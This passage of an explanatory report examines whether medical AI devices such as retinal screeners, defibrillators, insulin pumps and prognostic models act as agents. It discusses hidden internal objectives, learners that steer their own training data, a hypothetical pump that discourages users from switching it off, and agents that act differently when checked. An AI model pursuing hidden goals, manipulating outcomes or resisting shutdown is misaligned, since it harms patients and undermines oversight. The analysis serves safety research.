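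The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will harm a patient, and two theories explain the evidence equally well. One gives an 80% chance of harm and the other gives 0%. The system would average the two and answer 40%. A system that had settled on one of the theories might confidently answer 0%.

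Several features should keep the system from acquiring goals. It learns from a fixed set of data and changes only its own parameters, so nothing rewards it for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to the choice among saved versions of the model, which developers may not base on how each version's predictions turned out in use. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training data records most text as "someone wrote X", which is true whether or not X is. The system can then learn that people plead for their lives or lie to get what they want without learning to do either itself.

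*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting an AI's affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. A retinal classifier has little of any of the three. It is evidence that a predictor can be useful without goals, but we can infer little from it about whether a far more intelligent predictor would remain without them.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but does not give a finished algorithm for it. The design also would not remove the pressure that Gwern describes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. To prevent this, they propose legal measures and having another copy of the system block dangerous answers.

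### A search inside the network

Training could also produce goals that nobody intended. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a network trained on one task might develop an internal search process with its own objective. That objective could match the developers' intentions on every test and differ from them later. Such a network would still be a fixed function when viewed from the outside.

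The fixed-function argument rests on the assumption that the classifier was not an agent to begin with, so it cannot rule out a hidden search inside the classifier. If one existed, removing the human reader would not have created it, but would have removed someone who might have noticed its effects.

IDx-DR is very unlikely to be planning toward a hidden goal. Planning would not help it find lesions in small patches of retina, and with no memory and only a few possible messages, it would have almost no way to advance such a goal.

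Large general-purpose models are another matter, and Bengio and colleagues try to show that even there the danger can be small. They consider harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers, each consistent with the rest. Such patterns should be very rare among all the predictors that training could produce, and training that ignores consequences has no reason to seek them out. Their main theorem puts this as a bound:

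P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any one level of training error, before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

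Those figures are only an illustration. The theorem is proven, but so far only argument supports the claim that R and C are small for a real system. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a model might hold beliefs internally that it cannot put into words, which would make a hidden search harder to find.

The guarantee does not cover errors caused only by too little data or computing power. That limit is reasonable for a safety argument about goals, but in a clinic these errors are most of the problem.

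### What does change when the reader leaves

Removing the human reader doesn't change the function the classifier computes, but more of its errors affect patients. Without radiologists, the 20 cancers in exams that the AI labeled normal in PRAIM would have been missed at screening.

A software error can also affect far more patients than a single doctor's error could. Suppose 1,000 clinics each screen 100 patients a year, of whom 10 have retinopathy. At a sensitivity of 87%, each clinic misses an average of 1.3 cases a year. If a faulty update lowers the sensitivity to 80%, the average rises to 2. No clinic would notice a difference of less than one patient a year, but across all the clinics the software would miss 700 more people a year. Human readers also make mistakes, but a thousand of them would be unlikely to get worse in the same way on the same day.

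The safeguards therefore have to fit the kind of risk:

| Risk | Where it comes from | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label reaches a patient | The limits of the test | Trials against a strong reference standard, a cautious threshold, repeat screening, clear liability |
| One fault affects many clinics | Identical software, or new equipment and patients that it handles badly | Local testing before use, gradual release of updates, pooled monitoring across sites, a way back to human reading |
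| Other software turns labels into a chain of actions | People connecting the classifier to new tools | Review of the whole product, limits on what it can do without approval |
| A system pursues a goal in ways nobody intended | Training or instructions that reward outcomes | Fewer affordances, tests that change the consequences of its actions, independent monitoring, reliable shutdown |

Applying safeguards meant for agents to a classifier, or the reverse, wastes effort. An off switch that the software cannot resist does little for a patient whose retinopathy the software missed. Reviewing a sample of outputs can reveal a serious breakdown in a classifier, but it is much weaker protection against a capable agent. Each of an agent's steps may look reasonable on its own while the steps together cause harm. Some agents might also behave differently when they can tell they are being checked.

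## Insulin pumps and defibrillators that treat by themselves

A result from IDx-DR has no effect on a patient until somebody acts on it, whereas automated defibrillators and insulin pumps treat the patient directly, without a clinician approving each shock or dose. The insulin pump also works toward a target glucose level that its user has set. If acting directly and having a target were enough to make something an agent, these pumps, which many people with diabetes already wear, would count as agents.

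### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle contracts chaotically and stops pumping blood. Irreversible brain damage and death can follow within five minutes, often before an ambulance arrives. An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets a bystander treat the patient. The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the AED uses them to record the heart's electrical signal and determine whether the rhythm calls for a shock, as *Radiated radiofrequency immunity testing of automated external defibrillators* explains.

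*Network of Automated External Defibrillators in Poland before the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* distinguishes semi-automatic AEDs, which give the shock when a bystander presses a button, from fully automatic AEDs, which give it without anyone pressing a button. Both types have clinical autonomy, because most bystanders can't read an electrocardiogram and have no basis for overruling the AED's diagnosis. The button mainly gives them a chance to check that nobody is touching the patient.

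Hospitals can also leave a fully automatic defibrillator connected to a patient at risk of cardiac arrest. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a European trial of one such device in 117 people. The paper recommends that physicians decide in advance when and how the device will react, much as they would prescribe a drug.

The rule for giving a shock can have several steps. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* evaluates an AED whose software analyzes the heart rhythm during chest compressions. Each analysis takes 16 seconds, and the AED ignores the result until compressions have gone on for at least a minute. If it then detects a shockable rhythm, the rescuer pauses for a five-second analysis that confirms or rejects the shock. Otherwise the AED keeps checking until two minutes are up.

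Older shock advice algorithms compare features of the signal with set thresholds, while many newer ones use machine learning. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) reports that the threshold methods have fallen short of the American Heart Association's accuracy recommendations. But in a small Danish test described in *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Betzer and Lyngby, 2016), an AED classified all 20 rhythms correctly in an average of 6.7 seconds, while 14 ambulance workers averaged 93% correct in 6.4 seconds.

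An AED analyzes the heart's rhythm again after each shock and may then call for another. This is a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. But the AED's rule for when to shock is fixed, so it would call for shocks in the same situations even if they began to injure hearts instead of restoring their rhythm. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the AED is no more an agent than IDx-DR, even though it acts on the patient much more directly.

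### One cycle of an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood, and too much can cause hypoglycemia, in which glucose falls so low that they may have a seizure or lose consciousness.

Omnipod 5, from the US company Insulet, delivers insulin through a Pod, a small pump that sticks to the skin and contains the control software. A separate sensor on the body measures glucose. Engineers call the system a hybrid closed loop because users tell it when they are about to eat and give themselves a dose for the meal, while the software adjusts the insulin the rest of the time.

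It does this by model predictive control (MPC), which repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. The sensor sends a new glucose reading to the Pod.
2. A mathematical model predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes for different series of doses.
3. The software calculates a cost for each series and selects the one with the lowest cost.
4. The pump delivers the first dose in that series, and the software discards the rest.
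5. Five minutes later, the cycle starts again with a new reading.

Discarding most of the plan keeps an error in one prediction from affecting more than a few minutes of treatment. *Human Digital Twin for Personalized Elderly Type 2 Diabetes Management* describes the same procedure in an experimental controller that works in 15-minute steps.

Insulet keeps its exact algorithm private. Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise*, write that an earlier version minimized two things at once: the gap between predicted glucose and the target, and the gap between the dose and the patient's usual background rate. A simplified cost function with both parts is

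cost = (G₃₀ − target)² + (G₆₀ − target)² + w × (dose ÷ usual dose − 1)²

G₃₀ and G₆₀ are the predicted glucose levels 30 and 60 minutes ahead, and w is the weight given to departures from the usual dose.

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood), the usual dose is 0.05 units every five minutes, and w is 125. At the usual dose, the model predicts 165 mg/dL in 30 minutes and 160 in 60. Each extra 0.05 units per cycle would lower the 30-minute prediction by only 1 mg/dL and the 60-minute prediction by 5, because insulin under the skin acts slowly.

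| Dose every five minutes | Predicted glucose in 30 minutes | Predicted glucose in 60 minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166 | 165 | 6,286 |
| 0.05 units (usual) | 165 | 160 | 5,525 |
| 0.10 units | 164 | 155 | 5,066 |
| 0.15 units | 163 | 150 | 4,909 |
| 0.20 units | 162 | 145 | 5,054 |

Triple the usual dose has the lowest cost in the table, so the pump delivers 0.15 units and waits for the next reading. Omnipod 5's exercise setting raises the target to 150 mg/dL, and with that target the usual dose would have the lowest cost instead.

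Real cost functions are more complicated. The one in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* doesn't penalize glucose inside a set zone, but it does penalize glucose that changes quickly. It also gives separate weights to doses above and below the usual rate.

### The RADIANT trial

Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues compared Omnipod 5 with daily injections in RADIANT, a randomized trial published in 2026 as *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults*. They enrolled 188 people aged 4 to 70 at 19 hospitals in the UK, Belgium and France. All had type 1 diabetes that injections were not controlling well, and all already wore glucose sensors. For 13 weeks, 125 used Omnipod 5 and 63 kept injecting.

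The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 8.1% to 7.2% with Omnipod 5 and from 8.1% to 8.0% with injections, an adjusted difference of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0).

Time in range is the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Omnipod's *RADIANT Trial* reports that it rose by about 22 percentage points (5.4 hours a day) more with Omnipod 5 than with injections. People who started with less than 30% of their time in range gained about 30 points.

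The extra insulin did not cause much more low glucose. In Omnipod's *RADIANT RCT*, time below 70 mg/dL rose by about a third of a percentage point with Omnipod 5, to 2.56%, and by about 1.1 points with injections, to 2.27%. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis during the 13-week trial. There was one case of each in a 13-week extension, when everyone used Omnipod 5 (Gillard, 2025, *Omnipod 5 AID system RADIANT extension study results*).

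Insulet funded the trial, and everyone involved knew who had the pump. This matters less than usual because the main results came from a blood test and a sensor. A bigger limitation is that the injection group had no pump of any kind, so the trial measured the combined benefit of a pump and its software. A pump without automation might have provided some of that benefit.

Insulet's newer software automates more of the insulin dosing. The FDA (2026) cleared the Omnipod 6 algorithm in June after a crossover trial in which 132 people used both it and Omnipod 5. In a further phase, participants tried to give themselves no more than three doses a day. They gave nearly 50% fewer manual doses than people had with Omnipod 5, and their time in the target glucose range was not meaningfully different.

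### What regulators require

The FDA created a device class for this kind of software in 2019, after the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care submitted an application. Although the software delivers a drug that can kill, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts it in Class II, the same class as retinal screening software, which only produces a label.

Manufacturers must provide clinical data and a study showing that ordinary users can operate the device safely. The software may generally work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose. It must record its commands and alarms so that people can investigate failures, and it must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. The rule sets no maximum dose, but manufacturers must show that their own limits control the risks.

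Omnipod 5's limits on insulin delivery depend partly on how much information the software has. If no sensor data arrive for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than the background rate that the user and clinician programmed, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The software also delivers insulin more cautiously until the user puts on a second Pod (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2021, *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*). An alert warns users about maximum insulin delivery. The FDA (2025) has since allowed a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL, based on a simulated trial. It has also allowed a change that lets users stay in automated mode after they acknowledge one of the alerts.

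The decision summary also warns against using the software while taking hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers. Hydroxyurea can make the sensor read too high, and the software would then deliver too much insulin. The software's target applies to the sensor's reading, which is normally close to the patient's glucose but can differ from it.

In the study that supported Omnipod 5's original clearance, 240 people used the system for three months. Three had severe hypoglycemia, which the FDA's summary does not attribute to the automation. One had ketoacidosis, probably because insulin was not entering the body properly at the infusion site. The software can only command a dose, so improving its planning would not have prevented the ketoacidosis.

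### If insulin worked differently

An insulin controller plans ahead, but it may still fail the test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The result depends on whether the controller's model can change.

If insulin began to raise glucose and the model reflected this, the software in the example above would stop the insulin, because stopping would now rank best among its options. With a fixed model, it would still deliver a triple dose. Glucose would rise, and the software would keep increasing the dose until it reached its limit, because new readings would not change the rule for turning readings into doses.

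Some controllers do revise their models. CamAPS FX, which came out of research at the University of Cambridge, adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes how it also recalculates the user's insulin sensitivity (how far a unit lowers glucose) and how long each dose stays active. So if an illness made insulin less effective, the same glucose readings could lead to different doses.

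Omnipod 5 adapts less directly. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the software recalculates the usual background rate each time the user changes the Pod, based on the insulin the person has needed over about six days, with recent days counting most. This works if insulin becomes weaker, because the pump has to deliver more, which raises the usual rate. The same method would probably make things worse if insulin raised glucose.

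| | If insulin became half as strong | If insulin began to raise glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Doses change only because the readings do | Doses rise to the limit |
| Omnipod 5 | The usual rate rises over several days | The usual rate probably rises too |
| CamAPS FX | The estimate of insulin sensitivity falls | The estimate probably cannot become negative |
| A person with diabetes | Takes more insulin | Stops taking it and calls a doctor |

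CamAPS FX comes closest to passing the test, but only for changes that its designers anticipated. Even that result depends on what counts as a rule and what counts as an event, the problem that MacDermott and colleagues raised. If the rule includes the procedure for updating the model, CamAPS FX always follows the same rule. If the rule is only the current method of choosing a dose, CamAPS FX adapts to the effects of insulin and has a little agency.

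### Why this kind of planning is not very worrying

An adaptive insulin controller has some of the properties safety researchers look for in an agent. It acts directly on the world and chooses actions based on their predicted outcomes. The argument that goals lead systems to gather resources and resist shutdown seems to apply to it, at least in principle.

In practice, the argument fails because the controller's model leaves out resources and shutdown. The model predicts glucose from doses, recent readings and sometimes meals. It has no variable for money, computing power or access to other systems, so gaining them cannot improve the score the controller gives a series of doses. Automated dosing stops when a user switches Omnipod 5 to manual mode, but the controller cannot plan to avoid this because its calculations assume that the pump will deliver every planned dose.

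The controller can only change the insulin dose, within limits. It could not argue with a user, hide a reading or copy itself to another device, even if its model somehow rated those actions highly. It also plans only an hour ahead. CamAPS FX calculates insulin needs for the next 2.5 to 4 hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, but that is still too short to plan a strategy against the people in charge of it.

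These systems are beginning to model their users' habits. The Omnipod 6 algorithm adapts to how often people give themselves doses, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes experimental controllers that anticipate meals from a person's past eating. Anticipating a meal requires a much simpler model of the user than predicting that they will switch the system off if they lose trust in it.

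An insulin pump system could be more worrying if a company kept the same glucose target but trained the system to maximize time in range over a year and let it send messages to users. People who switch the automation off would probably spend less time in range, so training could favor messages that discourage them from switching it off.

### An elaborate thermostat

Skeptics can reasonably object that even an adaptive insulin controller is only an elaborate thermostat. A thermostat also has a target, acts without anyone's approval and responds to the results. Calling an insulin pump a planner may overstate what its arithmetic does.

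The worked example supports them. The software does not need to compare five doses, because a formula gives the best one directly:

dose = usual dose × [1 + (a + 5c) ÷ 151]

Here a and c are how far glucose would be above the target in 30 and 60 minutes at the usual dose. In the example, a is 55 and c is 50, so the formula gives about three times the usual dose, as the table did. A nurse could apply the formula without knowing what it was for. Engineers can do something similar for many real controllers by calculating the best response to every possible input in advance and storing the answers.

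The usual reply to the thermostat comparison is that MPC predicts future glucose instead of only reacting to the current reading. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* draws the same contrast with an older method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which it calls "purely reactive". Prediction helps because sensor readings lag and insulin takes time to act. If glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling fast, a device that compared only the current reading with a target of 110 would give extra insulin, while MPC would cut the dose.

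But this does not separate the two very clearly. A PID controller also responds to how fast glucose is changing, as *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* explains, so it could cut the dose too. Adaptation is a better dividing line, since the 5 and the 151 in the formula depend on how strongly insulin acts, and a controller that re-estimates this changes its own formula. Even then, some household thermostats adapt by learning how quickly a home warms up, without raising concerns about their goals.

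The thermostat comparison is therefore fair for a controller with a fixed model and only slightly unfair for today's adaptive ones, but it may not hold for much longer. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual equations with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The controller uses the network to simulate how a patient would respond to many possible series of doses, and concentrates on the most promising. A short formula probably couldn't describe how it chooses. The researchers have tested it on virtual patients, and they added a separate layer of fixed rules that keeps every dose within set limits.

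## Predictors that change what they predict

An insulin pump is designed to change the glucose level it measures. Software that only makes predictions can also end up in a closed loop, often without anyone planning it. Doctors use a model's predictions to decide which patients to treat, treatment changes those patients' outcomes, and their records become training data for the model's next version.

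*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%, and a model predicts less than that for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. They stop getting ECMO and more of them die, so the new records seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't notice, because none of them receive it.

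Diagnostic programs are less prone to this problem than programs that predict the future. IDx-DR reports on disease already present in the photographs, and a referral cannot change what they show. Its referrals could still skew its training data if Digital Diagnostics retrained it only on specialists' findings. Specialists mostly examine the patients it refers, so the cases it missed would rarely appear in that data.

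### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this loop mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In its example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes a default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong that model is about a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

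PR(θ) = E [ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases. A good model can therefore be defined in two ways. A stable model produces data on which no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data gives back the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

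Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas work for patients. Suppose a hospital has two equal-sized groups of patients. Without a model, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group die. Doctors then start treating patients less intensively when the model predicts a high risk of death, and more intensively when it predicts a low one. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the group's death rate rises or falls by 2 points.

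The hospital's first model learns from the old records and predicts that 70% of the high-risk group will die. Once doctors act on this prediction, 74% of the group die. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the death rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the death rate both converge to 75%.

| Model | Predicted deaths in the high-risk group | Actual deaths once doctors use the model | Average squared error |
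|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts a death rate of 83%, but only 77% die. It still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions push death rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the size of its errors, and it is the worst of the three for a patient in the high-risk group.

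If μ is how far the death rate starts from 50% and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable prediction is μ ÷ (1 − ε) away from 50% and the optimal prediction is μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) away. Both μ and ε are 0.2 in the example. With no feedback, ε is zero and the two predictions are the same.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two can be far apart when those conditions don't hold.

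### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A company that monitors its model after release usually checks whether the predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check because the harm it does to people makes its predictions come true.

Their example is a cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised the center to use it less. The center decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest, because it considers the side effects easier to justify for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment.

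But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, according to a 1966 study that van Amsterdam and colleagues cite. The center is therefore giving radiotherapy to patients who don't benefit from it and withholding it from those who do.

The usual measure of how well such a model separates patients is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose the center has 100 patients with each kind of tumor, and radiotherapy doubles survival for fast-growing tumors but does nothing for slow-growing ones:

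| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die and the AUC rises, because the new policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

By contrast, a model that helps patients can lower its own AUC. Suppose a clinic starts giving a cholesterol drug to 100 patients whom a model puts at high risk of a heart attack, and the number of heart attacks among them falls from 40 to 20. Another 100 patients are at low risk and have 10 heart attacks either way. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the patients it ranked as high-risk now have fewer heart attacks. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the radiotherapy model.

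Calibration is a more revealing check. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this test after release because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumors survive. But the cholesterol model would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after release has changed nobody's outcome. Doctors either made the same decisions as before or changed only decisions that didn't affect outcomes. If a model loses calibration, the hospital therefore knows that something has changed, but it still has to find out whether patients are better or worse off.

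Retraining would remove even this warning. The next radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors, which is now correct, and the center would keep withholding treatment. In Perdomo's terms, the model would be stable. The recent data would also include no patients with fast-growing tumors who had received radiotherapy, so they could not show that it helps.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Both ideas require good records of who acted on which prediction, and the second also requires that some doctors ignored the model.

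Van Amsterdam and colleagues base their result on mathematics and simulations, and their cancer center is hypothetical. Their proofs cover a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but doctors do use predictions this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from too much treatment. In the simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

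Van Amsterdam and colleagues want developers to measure what happens to patients. They think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict how a patient would do under each treatment. Such a model would have predicted 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for the fast-growing tumors, and the center would probably have treated them.

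### Hidden incentives

The radiotherapy model makes deaths more predictable by accident. A training process could also favor models because they make outcomes more predictable, and some AI safety researchers have tested when this happens.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can improve their scores either by predicting better or by changing the future data so that it is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the data hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They designed two very simple problems, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden.

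In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best immediate guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will not vary at all in the next round. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it learns to do this.

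The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round's points, so it should always defect.

Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests. Failures appeared when the researchers added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has made its own future easier scores well at the next comparison, so it gets copied. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failures more common.

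| Training arrangement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce the current error | Prediction | Passed |
| Gradient descent with population-based training | Prediction | Often failed with large populations |
| REINFORCE, which makes rewarded actions more likely | Dilemma | Passed |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Dilemma | Often failed with large populations |
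| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE process adjusting it | Dilemma | Failed when the second process counted rewards over several rounds |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with nothing added | Dilemma | Failed in three of five runs |

The Q-learning result is the most surprising, because this learner had no second process selecting it and was supposed to ignore the future. According to Krueger and colleagues, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is collecting the reward for that. This correlation makes cooperation look better than it is. In the failed runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

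They also simulated a news site whose recommendations change what readers like and which readers come back. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to exploit such an incentive.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its environment, another gets the benefit. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

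### When retraining could select for steering

These were toy problems with very small models, and none involved patients. But they help show which ways of updating a medical model would be risky.

Suppose a company trains several candidate models and scores them all on the same past records. The data a model would produce later does not affect its score, so this process does not select for models that steer outcomes. The company can still end up with a harmful stable model, as the cancer center did.

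The risk is greater if the company scores each version on patients whom that version has already affected. For example, it might sell the radiotherapy model to two hospitals with different thresholds. One hospital withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumors, and the other treats everyone. The AUC is 0.71 at the first hospital and 0.60 at the second. If the company kept the better-scoring version, it would be choosing the one that causes more deaths. Doing this repeatedly would select for models that make patients' deaths easier to predict.

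Neither version in this story plans anything. Both could be locked, and the fixed-function argument would apply to each. But the update process as a whole responds to how its models affect patients, which is a reason to follow Kenton and colleagues and include that process when looking for agency. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set their rule on choosing among saved versions of a model for the same reason.

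This kind of selection is probably weak in medicine today. Companies compare a few versions over months or years, while population-based training compares many learners over many rounds. Selection would be stronger if a company tested hundreds of variants automatically and kept the winners.

Some researchers deliberately train models to minimize performative risk, and Miller and colleagues developed methods for doing so. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) explains that this is difficult because developers can observe the effects only of models they have already released, so they have to extrapolate to new ones.

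In medicine, the choice of loss would matter more than the method. Minimizing performative risk with prediction error as the loss leads to models like the one that predicted 83% in the hospital example. If the loss counts deaths instead, doctors want it minimized, but the resulting system gives its outputs because of their expected effect on patients, which is much closer to agency than anything IDx-DR does.

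*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a newer kind of test, which looks for drift in a data stream caused by the model's own predictions. It would be a useful addition to a monitor like ATMON, which looks for drift from any source. Unlike this test, Krueger's unit tests can show whether the training process rewards influence. A medical company could adapt those unit tests by simulating patients whose outcomes depend on the predictions, running its own update process on them, and checking whether the simulated patients get worse.

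### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The rules for changing a medical model partly determine how it learns from its patients. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new application. This approach fits poorly with software that companies want to improve every few months.

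The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. A company describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA introduced the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The plans are optional. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices, and it recommends three parts:

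- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks.

In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an earlier version of the guidance, staff said that the protocol should set acceptance criteria in advance. They gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers in images taken using a drug. The plan allows the company to retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A new version that processes images 20% faster and is just as accurate can go on sale immediately. A version for a different dose of the drug needs a new application because the plan does not mention other doses.

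Plans can cover manual or automatic updates, either for every customer or for a single hospital or patient, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). FDA staff suggested that companies set clear boundaries on automatic updates.

In June 2026, the FDA added to its regulations a device category for software with such a plan. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) puts this software, which takes measurements from medical images, in Class II. The order formalizes a February 2023 decision about a Caption Health program that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that it pumps out with each beat.

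Under the order, companies must document the planned changes and how they will test them, assess the risks, and use test data independent of the training data. The labeling must state that the device has a plan, give a version history, and explain how users will learn about updates.

The order names two risks from the updates: a new version could be inaccurate, or users could misunderstand what has changed. It does not mention the risk that the software's output will influence its later training data. The omission is reasonable for ejection fraction, because experts can measure the same images again whatever the doctor did next, but it would be a serious gap in a rule for software that predicts survival.

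### Scheduled updates and continuous learning

A device that learns continuously changes its own parameters during use. The difference from scheduled updates affects how easily people can catch a problem:

| | Scheduled, tested updates | Continuous learning from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| When the model changes | When the company releases a new version | During use, possibly after every patient |
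| Checks before a change affects patients | People can test each version | Mostly automatic limits |
| Same input, same output | Yes, until the next version | Not necessarily |
| Detecting feedback | The company can compare patients' outcomes between versions | Harder, because the model and the data change together |

If the cancer center retrained its model on a schedule, such as once a year, it would still reach the same harmful stable model, only later. An acceptance test based on AUC would not prevent this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the FDA's guiding principles on these grounds, because the principles seem to focus monitoring on predictive performance.

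A partial remedy is to keep some records from before the model's first release and test every new version on them. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors where the old records show 40%, and somebody would have to explain the difference. Old records become less useful as treatments change, so this works best in the first few years.

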